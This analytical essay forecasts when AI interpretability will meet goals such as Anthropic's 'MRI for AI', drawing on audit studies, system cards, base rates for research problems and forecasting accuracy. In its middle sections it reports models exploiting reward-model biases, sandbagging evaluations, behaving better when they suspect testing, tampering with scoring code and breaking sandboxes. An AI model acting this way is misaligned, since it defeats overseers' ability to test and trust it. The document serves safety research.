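Yudkowsky's question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a title that begins *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*. He asks whether anyone will by then have looked inside a language model and found a useful pattern whose meaning researchers in AI and cognitive science would not have recognised in 2006.

Yudkowsky asks whether researchers can explain any of the thinking that lets language models do what older AI couldn't, such as hold a realistic conversation or invent a funny joke. His starting point is a study in which researchers claimed to have found where GPT-J, a language model, stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. They could change it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. He doesn't count this, because AI pioneers could have written the same fact into a program by hand. He also excludes spatial coordinates, linear regression,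 nearest-neighbour search and learning algorithms that neuroscientists knew about by 2006.

Some published results might qualify. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotating around it. Few people in 2006 would have guessed that a language model would add this way. But Yudkowsky could reply that the trigonometry is centuries old and that computers could already add in 2006.

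Readable neurons are probably weak evidence for a "yes" too. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models, but a neuron for the Titanic represents something people already knew about. People and AI systems label a neuron by finding a concept that fits it, so they are most likely to miss unfamiliar patterns, which are the kind Yudkowsky is asking about.

Yudkowsky decides the outcome by his own judgement, so the market price combines the chance of a discovery with the chance that it persuades him. The price was 26% in May 2026, after 789 people had traded. Cammarata's essay came out five months later, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, read Yudkowsky's reaction as only slightly more hopeful about AI in general. The May price will have a Brier score of 0.07 if the question resolves "no" and 0.55 if it resolves "yes".

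### Amodei's two dates

Amodei's essay states Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years (2030 to 2035).

The company's long-run aspiration, which he called an "MRI for AI", is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem. These include tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) could exploit. The scan would also describe the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment worked.

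A company can set a goal it doesn't expect to reach, because ambitious goals attract people and money. The 2027 goal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Amodei gave it more than a 50% chance. His 5–10-year statement is a forecast, but "bet strongly" could mean any probability from about 70% to 95%.

Anthropic's deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than a month away, or before it ends, which is almost thirteen months away.

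"Most model problems" is harder to assess because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish twice and checking how many were caught both times, and the same method could work here. Suppose behavioural tests find 20 problems in a model, and a separate team using only interpretability finds 12, including 8 of the same ones. If the two methods are independent, interpretability finds about 40% of all problems (8 of 20), so its 12 finds imply a total of about 30. But problems that are hard to find by one method are probably hard to find by the other, so the true total is likely to be higher and interpretability's share lower.

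A scan that works "reliably" should also raise few false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and a scan catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged models will have a hidden goal. If each alarm creates weeks of work for a company's staff, they may start ignoring the alarms.

In a reasonable test, outsiders would plant a different problem in each of 20 current frontier models, or versions of them, and leave another 20 unchanged. One team would use interpretability tools, while an equally skilled team could only talk to the models. To succeed, the first team would have to identify more than half of the planted problems, wrongly flag no more than one clean model, and do better than the other team. Researchers have already run similar but smaller experiments.

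### What blind audits have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a blind audit, in which the investigators didn't know what problem they were looking for. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

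Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Amodei, describing what appears to be the same experiment, wrote that some of the successful teams had made productive use of interpretability tools. But they could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with interpretability alone.

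Automated auditors did much worse on the same model. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When many agents investigated and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, which is still short of "most".

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators used a more adversarial setup. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A blue team tried to identify these by questioning the models, examining their internals or giving them more training, but couldn't do so reliably. Questioning failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the internals seemed more promising, but it was also unreliable.

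*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools most directly. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the model doesn't disclose when asked. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools could help, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't improve the investigator's results, apparently because using a tool well in an open-ended investigation is a separate skill.

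These results fall well short of Anthropic's 2027 goal. They also come from planted problems, which may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Planted behaviours might be easier to find, because adding them to an otherwise finished model could leave an unusually clear trace, or harder, because researchers sometimes train the model to conceal them. Success on planted problems is therefore necessary for confidence in a scan but not enough.

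### What system cards add

Companies publish system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks, when they release new models. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, contains one of the clearest examples of interpretability helping with a real model. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations that represented its suspicion of being tested, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Researchers would have struggled to show this with ordinary behavioural tests.

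The method, activation steering, was fairly simple. It adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model is running. Nanda (2025) discusses this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has since become a bigger problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company uses interpretability as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

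Amodei's 2025 expectation that interpretability would probably become a key part of testing the most capable models has therefore held up fairly well. But system cards also show that Anthropic is still far from the brain scan he described. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change followed disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not a scan that had found the problem in advance.

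Lindsey calls his team's work on incidents like these forensic. The team tries to establish what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. This is valuable but easier than detecting an unknown problem, because investigators already know which conversation to examine. They could use a tool to explain every incident correctly, and the tool would still fall short of Anthropic's 2027 goal if it never detected one beforehand.

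### Anthropic's goal for October 2026

Anthropic also had a less demanding target in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording, from 19 February 2026. By 1 October, the company would assess its models' alignment using both interpretability and other techniques. It would "aim to" use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

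Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of this goal that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. One concern was that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the release schedule allowed. The company also planned to test its arguments thoroughly, probably by running its assessments on models it had deliberately misaligned.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on misaligned models and published the findings, though less extensively than it had intended.

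The goal was for interpretability to add information, but Anthropic's update shows only that it uses interpretability regularly. A method can appear in every system card without changing any conclusions. Anthropic could have supported the claim that interpretability adds information by listing problems that it found and behavioural tests missed, or by having two teams assess the same model, one with interpretability tools and one without.

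Anthropic did apply this kind of standard to another part of the goal. It had started reviewing samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The reviews found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running them routinely. Its update contains no similar comparison for interpretability.

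Interpretability probably did provide some extra information, as it had in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment before Anthropic set the goal. "Partly met" seems fair because Anthropic used interpretability regularly, but did less testing than planned and didn't demonstrate the added value in its update. Anthropic only promised to "aim to" reach the goal, so someone who gives that wording more weight could reasonably call the interpretability part met.

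Another goal from the same page was much easier to judge. Anthropic was moderately confident that by January 2027 it could build an internal method that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws, at finding jailbreaks. It later compared an automated system with the best human submissions on 24 combinations of questions and safety classifiers. The system won 23 comparisons and tied the other, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Anthropic evaluated its own system, but it did show what it counted.

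In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) writes that it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. It says it retired the alignment goal because it wants more time to consider which goals are most effective. As of 19 October, it had not set a replacement that mentions interpretability.

It still expects to carry out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. But that expectation has no fixed deadline, because it depends on when AI reaches that level.

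### Away from full understanding

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had focused on fully understanding models by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

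Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda said in 2025 that models were too complex and messy for interpretability to robustly guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, which is roughly what the top of Hubinger's scale requires. Lindsey, however, says Anthropic made its change because current safety work increasingly needs interpretability. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read only their outputs may miss more problems. Anthropic's change is therefore weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, though it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to need full understanding for the most urgent work.

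The new priorities probably help with the 2027 goal, because a monitor can catch a problem without anyone understanding the whole network. Some of the work could be ready before the end of 2027, since 6 to 18 months from December 2026 is June 2027 to June 2028. How the new priorities affect the 2030–2035 target depends on what Amodei meant. If a reliable diagnosis is enough, practical work may be the fastest way to meet it. But he also described an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, and the team most closely associated with that aim has given it less priority.

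Amodei saw this as a race between interpretability and capabilities, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead over China to get interpretability ready. Capabilities have kept advancing quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

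Anthropic has since delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*. These projects cover security, monitoring and alignment, so interpretability will get only part of the benefit. Even if interpretability got all of it, six weeks is short compared with the 5–10 years that Amodei expected his MRI to take.

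## How long do research problems in machine learning take to solve?

Five of the seven prominent interpretability targets are still open, and the last is due by 2035. Looking at how long similar problems have taken can help us judge whether that is enough time, but it is hard to decide which problems count as similar. Typical waits range from about three years to more than a century, depending on the reference class.

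### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks have the clearest records, because everyone knows when a test came out and what the best score is. Here are seven well-known ones.

| Test | Launch | When it stopped being a useful measure of the best systems | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge: objects in photographs | 2010 | 2015, when a network made fewer errors than an estimate for humans | 5 |
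| ARC-AGI-1: visual puzzles | November 2019 | Early 2026, at 98% | 6.3 |
| MMLU: exam questions | September 2020 | December 2023, at 90% | 3.3 |
| MATH: contest problems | March 2021 | September 2024, at about 95% | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | August 2024 | February 2026, when OpenAI said it no longer measured coding ability | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder visual puzzles | March 2025 | February 2026, at about 85% | 0.9 |
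| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | July 2025 | September 2026, at 98% | 1.2 |

The median time to solve a problem is 3.3 years, but solution times depend a lot on what counts as solved. The ImageNet challenge allowed a network five guesses per picture. With only one guess, accuracy didn't pass 90% until about 2021, so by that standard the problem took 11 years to solve instead of five.

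The four tests from before 2022 lasted three to six years, and the three newer ones lasted 18 months or less. Some of that acceleration is real, and forecasters didn't expect MATH to be solved so quickly. But a test launched in 2025 can't have lasted four years by the end of 2026, so recent tests can appear in the table only if they were solved quickly. Adversarial CIFAR-10, the test with subtly altered images, is a slow case. Researchers have used it since about 2017, and the best score was still below 80% in 2024.

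*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger sample of 60 language tests. It classed a test as highly saturated if the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the gap's standard error, was below about 0.6, meaning that the top five models were too close to tell apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

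That difference is surprisingly small. If every test had the same constant chance of saturating each year, and 43% had saturated at an average age of one year, about 94% should have saturated after five. The difference may be small because some tests saturate almost at once while others last for many years. The sample may also be skewed. Akhtar and colleagues mostly kept tests that developers still reported and that had up-to-date leaderboards, so they probably left out old tests that saturated quickly and fell out of use.

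The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for test size. To stop huge tests from dominating, they treated a test with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the gap is 0.6 standard errors with 32 questions, on the border of high saturation, but 3.4 with all 1,000, which makes the two models easy to tell apart. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of the tests changed little, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category on the five-category saturation scale.

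When scores on a test stop improving, nobody can tell whether they will stay flat or suddenly rise, so a flat score doesn't show that the test will remain unsolved for long. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes three patterns in published results: steady growth, as on ImageNet; a long halt, as on the video test UCF101; and a halt followed by a burst, as on a protein-classification test.

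The biggest problem with using this class to forecast interpretability is that somebody can already answer and mark a benchmark's questions, even if current systems fail them. A benchmark's lifetime therefore measures how long AI takes to catch up with existing human knowledge, which may have little to do with how long it takes to discover something nobody knows.

### From first publication to wide use

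New methods have usually taken longer to spread than benchmarks have taken to saturate.

| Method | First published | In wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error | 1970 | 1986 | 16 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, for images | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM), for speech and text | 1997 | About 2015 | 18 |
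| Diffusion models, for generating images | 2015 | 2022 | 7 |
| The transformer, the basis of today's large language models | 2017 | 2019 | 2 |

The median delay is 16 years, and the range is 2 to 23. These dates are debatable. Kunihiko Fukushima published a forerunner of the convolutional network in 1980, and counting from then would lengthen the delay for convolutional networks to 32 years. But banks were already using these networks to read cheques in the 1990s, and taking that as the end date would shorten the delay to less than ten years.

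Much of the delay came from waiting for enough data and computing power. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained their 1989 network on about 7,000 handwritten digits. AlexNet, which made convolutional networks popular in 2012, was trained on 1.2 million photographs, using graphics processors that didn't exist in 1989. The transformer spread quickly, in part because it suited hardware that companies already owned.

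All five methods succeeded, which is why people remember them. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published a well-known paper on capsule networks in 2017, the same year as the transformer, but these networks have never been widely used. A fair sample would include every method published in a given year, and most of them would have no end date. The table would therefore be a poor guide to the prospects of a new interpretability method.

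Three of the five methods were published more than ten years before they became widely used. If a method does transform interpretability by 2036, there is a reasonable chance that someone has already published it.

### Lists of open problems

A list of research problems written in advance includes the ones that nobody went on to solve. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two co-authors, June 2016) set out five problems: preventing harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming their reward, supervising work that people can't easily check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions that differ from training.

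Ten years later, none of the five problems has a general solution, though there has been progress on some. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP model narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on altered versions of it by up to 75%. But in 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with the code that timed or scored its work, a clear example of gaming the reward.

Five problems unsolved for ten years make 50 problem-years without a solution. If the problems were independent and each had a 6% chance of being solved in any given year, the chance that all five would still be unsolved would be less than 5%. The true yearly rate is therefore probably below 6%, but this is a rough bound because the problems are related and the paper gave no criteria for when a problem counts as solved. Researchers may also reduce some of these problems year by year without ever declaring them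 solved.

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2022, contains much smaller problems, such as working out how a model sorts a list or closes brackets in code. A volunteer put them in a spreadsheet, and people bet on how many would have "existing work" by the start of 2025 in a play-money market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Twelve had existing work in July 2023, and 29, or 14.5%, had it at the deadline. The market price was 23% before the deadline, though only a handful of people traded.

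"Existing work" is much weaker than "solved", the word in the market's title. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* includes entries that their contributors describe as preliminary or as a partial solution, so 29 is too high as a count of solved problems. It is also too low as a count of attempted problems, because the spreadsheet misses a lot of work. Entries come from people who leave a comment, according to *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, the volunteer's announcement. For example, the sheet has nothing under "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?", a question about how models pick up a task from a few examples, although Eric Todd and colleagues published a partial answer in 2023.

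Problems without an entry gained one at an annual rate of about 10% in the first seven months and 6% after that. The rate probably fell partly because people did the easy problems first. At least four of the seven beginners' problems about simple algorithms have a finished entry, compared with none of the 23 about toy language models. If the 6% rate continued, half the list would have some recorded work by about 2033.

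It may not continue, because many of Nanda's problems concern small models, and researchers soon turned to sparse autoencoders and much larger models. The sheet doesn't distinguish problems that researchers lost interest in from those they tried and failed to solve.

### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has the longest record of problems with known dates. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, published by AI Impacts, uses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimates that half remain open after 117 years.

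Many of those conjectures were still open when AI Impacts collected the data, so Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open problem for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose researchers solve one of five problems after two years and another after five, while the other three remain open at ages 3, 8 and 10. Averaging the two solution times gives 3.5 years but ignores the open problems. Under Kaplan–Meier, four of the five problems, or 80%, were still open after year two. Only three were both open and under observation just before year five, and two of them stayed open past it, so the estimated share still open is 80% × 2/3, or 53%, which puts the median wait above five years.

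The method doesn't correct for bias in which conjectures make the list. Bergal notes that people may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, which would make conjectures look easier than they are. But a conjecture may also become famous for being especially hard, which would make them look harder. The curve is also based on few cases at the longest waits.

Bergal's data closely fit a constant chance of an open conjecture being solved each year. If this is right, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years has the same 6% chance of being solved in the next ten years as one posed last week.

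AI may already have made this rate obsolete. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said that AI models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research.

These successes don't give a new base rate, though, because nobody has published the number of attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says models are good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit", and warns of "a big sea of unreported failures". Speed is easier to assess. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked with Tao, estimates that any one of their results, which took the team a day or two, might have taken an expert a few months.

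Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that most of AI's help with Erdős problems amounted to an improved literature search, though in at least two cases a model found an original proof of an unproved result. When a search turns up an old solution, the problem was open for less time than people thought. Lists of open problems probably contain more of these, so they somewhat exaggerate how long problems take to solve.

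### A rule for things that haven't happened yet

No scan yet reliably finds most of a model's problems, so forecasters have no past successes to go on. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, proposes a way to forecast events without precedent. Davidson applied it to AGI, but the mathematics works for any event.

Davidson began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the last N days. His answer, (N + 1)/(N + 2), is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

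When Laplace's rule is applied to research, each year is a trial and a solution is a success. For a problem no one has yet tried to solve, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson calls this implausible for an ambitious project, because it implies a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. Two-year trials would give 83%, and one-month trials 99%.

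Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance, p. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n).

With p = 1/100, for example, the chance falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures. (Davidson's framework also lets the forecaster choose how quickly failure lowers the estimate. This is the setting he found most reasonable. The other end of his preferred range would give 1/300.)

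To get the chance over several years, first work out the chance that every one of them fails. The chance that next year fails is (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n). The year after that has one more failure behind it, so its chance is (1/p + n)/(1/p + n + 1). When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the next numerator. After m years, all that remains is

(1/p − 1 + n) / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

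Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

**m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)**

To apply the rule to interpretability over the next ten years, we can assume roughly eleven years of failure so far, counting from 2015, when Olah and two colleagues at Google published images of what an image-recognition network had learned to detect.

| First-year chance (p) | Chance in ten years, with no failures yet | Chance in ten years, after 11 years of failure |
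|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 45% |
| 1/10 | 53% | 33% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% |

The failures greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success but barely change the forecast of someone who didn't, so the starting date also matters little when p is small. Counting 20 years of failure instead of 11 lowers the 45% to 32% but leaves the other figure at 8%.

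Almost everything therefore depends on p, which Davidson chose using reference classes. He considered ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant class. He listed 11 successes, with a median of 75 years from start to finish. Because a list of successes is biased, he made a conservative estimate of 1/300 alongside an optimistic one of 1/50. From mathematical conjectures he estimated about 1/170. That class had the best data but was, in his view, the least relevant. For AGI he settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and admitted that all his arguments for these numbers were fairly weak.

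Under this rule, when p is 1/N, the chance of success within N − 1 years is 50%. The term 1/p − 1 is therefore the median wait that a forecaster expected at the start. The median wait for any class can be used directly in the formula, which makes classes easy to compare.

| Reference class | Median wait (years) | Chance in the next ten years, after 11 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks, launch to saturation | 3.3 | 41% |
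| Five methods, publication to wide use | 16 | 27% |
| Davidson's 11 ambitious technologies | 75 | 10% |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | 117 | 7% |

(Davidson's own conversion of the conjecture data, 1/170, gives 5%.)

The choice of class changes the answer by a factor of about six. The 11 years of failure are some evidence for the conjecture class. Under the rule, a problem from that class would have a 91% chance of staying unsolved that long, compared with 23% for a problem from the benchmark class. Someone who thought the two classes equally likely to be the right one in 2015 should now consider the conjecture class about four times as likely as the benchmark class.

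A commenter on Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the approach "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial and that the chance of success on it wouldn't tell us much about later trials anyway. Davidson concedes that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. He compared his rule with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, without knowing how many remain. After a few decades, the two gave results within a factor of two of each other.

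That defence works less well for a young field. In the step-by-step model, success is very unlikely in the early years because there has hardly been time to finish all the steps. If interpretability is still in those years, the rule overestimates the chance of success in the near future. Davidson's method also ignores evidence about how close researchers are, such as the results of blind audits, so it is a starting point for someone who hasn't looked at the research yet.

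### Counting researchers instead of years

A year in which 1,000 people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried a second version, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on the problem. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 10,000 to 10,100. This builds in diminishing returns, because each trial takes more work than the last.

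If total research grows by the same percentage every year, the number of trials per year is constant. Davidson assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, and that AI research was growing by about 11%, so a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. A third version, which counted the computation used to train the largest systems, gave 15%.

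The same adjustment turns the example's 11 years of failure and ten years ahead into about 27 and 25 "typical" years, since both are multiplied by 2.5. The chance of success doubles from 8% to 16% if p = 1/100, but rises only from 45% to 47% if p = 1/2, because the extra past failures then almost offset the extra future trials.

A small field can grow much faster than 11% a year, and the chance of success then depends on whether that growth has already happened or is still to come. Suppose the total effort on a problem doubled every year for 11 years, which adds up to 181 typical years of failure. If the doubling continues for another decade, p = 1/100 gives a 37% chance of success, but the total would have to grow a thousandfold, which is hard to imagine unless AI systems do most of the work. If growth slows to 11% a year, the chance is 8%, the same as with calendar years. A forecaster who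 raises an estimate because interpretability has attracted many people should check how many more are likely to join.

### Which class does interpretability belong to?

How long a research problem takes depends on the goal. Some interpretability goals are benchmarks. For example, getting an AI investigator to identify more of the planted behaviours in AuditBench could plausibly take a few years or less, because the task has known answers and an automatic score. However, far fewer people work on such tests than on coding or mathematics, and companies have less to gain from a high score.

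Explaining how a model performs one narrow task is similar to the problems on Nanda's list. Judging by that list, any particular problem may go unstudied for a decade, even if it isn't very hard. A forecaster should therefore be more confident that researchers will explain *some* new behaviours by 2030 than that they will explain a particular one chosen today.

Amodei's "MRI for AI" is more like Davidson's ambitious technologies than like a conjecture. It combines many problems whose answers nobody knows beforehand, and a serious field is explicitly trying to build it. A scan can also be useful long before it is complete, whereas a proof is either right or wrong. The 10% in the table is probably too low for a scan that works most of the time, but it could easily be too high for one that guarantees there are no hidden plans.

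Biology has a closer parallel than any of these classes, but it is only one case. In 1986, after more than a decade of work, John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The diagram didn't explain how the worm's nervous system works. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The diagram predicted the responses poorly, partly because the neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that bypass the mapped connections.

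Interpretability researchers have big advantages over those biologists. They know the exact strength of every connection in a network from the start, no signals travel outside those connections, and they can run the same experiment a million times on identical copies. But their job is also much bigger. Even GPT-2 XL, a small language model by today's standards, has about 300,000 neurons, and developers keep replacing the models that researchers study, while the worm's neurons have stayed the same. The 37 years between the worm's diagram in 1986 and the experiment support Nanda's doubt that a label for every neuron would amount to an explanation, but the two cases differ too much to predict from the worm when researchers will have one.

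## How much does accuracy fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

Accuracy presumably falls as forecasts reach further ahead, so anyone forecasting ten years out has to allow for the length of time as well as the difficulty of the problem. But researchers have mostly measured accuracy over a few months or years, and one study found that longer forecasts did slightly better.

### One year ahead

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

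The writers grade their own predictions, and another grader might judge the 13 partial hits differently. The overall hit rate would be 48% if all 13 counted as misses and 67% if they all counted as hits. How partial hits are counted matters most for the latest batch. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were full hits, compared with 31 of the previous 59, but five were partial. The hit rate therefore fell from 53% to 20% counting only full hits, but only from 59% to 45% with half credit for partial ones. The writers publish a reason for every verdict, so anyone can regrade the list, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

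Even with perfect grading, the hit rate wouldn't show how good the predictions were, because it doesn't account for difficulty. The writers argue, plausibly, that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, but they also chose those events.

Many of the failed predictions were just too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls. With a five-year deadline, the prediction would have been correct. A longer deadline can make it easier to predict that something will happen by a certain date, because being two years out matters less, but it doesn't make it easier to predict the best score on a test in a particular year.

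### Why longer forecasts can look more accurate

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists post questions and judge the outcomes themselves.

| Time until the outcome | Predictions | Brier score | Brier score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
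| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasts that reached furthest ahead had the lowest, and so the best, scores. The figure in the last column falls as people give more extreme probabilities, from 0.25 for always saying 50% to 0.09 for always saying 90%. Between the shortest and longest distances, this figure fell by 0.020 and the actual score fell by 0.022. The scores improved because people looking more than five years ahead gave more extreme probabilities, which the outcomes justified about as well as at shorter distances, probably because these people had picked easier questions.

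Dillon, by contrast, found that forecasts on Metaculus, where moderators settle the questions, were less accurate further ahead of the outcome. Across 798 questions, the crowd's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.151 in the last year before the outcome, 0.167 one to two years before and 0.169 earlier than that.

Mixing easy and hard questions can reverse the apparent effect of distance on accuracy, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, forecasts of both kinds of question get less accurate as they reach further ahead, but their average accuracy rises.

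| | One month ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on hard questions | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Brier score on easy questions | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Share of questions that are hard | 80% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Comparing forecasts of the same question is one way around the problem. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, does this using roughly 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook. Across all forecasts, the correlation between how far ahead a forecast was made and its Brier score was practically zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Within single questions, however, forecasts made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites.

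So accuracy does fall as forecasts reach further ahead, but these data can't show how much it would fall over ten years. niplav tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than random guesses. For PredictionBook as a whole, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. When niplav fitted the first type of curve to each question separately, the average was far longer than the age of the universe.

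Measuring how far ahead a forecast reached by when its question was actually settled introduces another bias. Dillon found that events happened less often than people expected, especially in long-range forecasts. A correction he fitted to the data lowers a 70% forecast to 64% when the question is less than a year away and to 49% when it is more than five years away, though he advises readers not to take it too seriously. He suspects that people are reluctant to give low probabilities to events that sound plausible.

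But part of this pattern would appear even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated. Suppose they give each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within six years, and 50 happen, spread evenly over the period. A question can close as soon as its event happens, so only about eight of those 50 questions stay open for more than five years. The questions about the other 50 events stay open for the full six years. Of the 58 events whose questions stay open for more than five years, only 14% happen.

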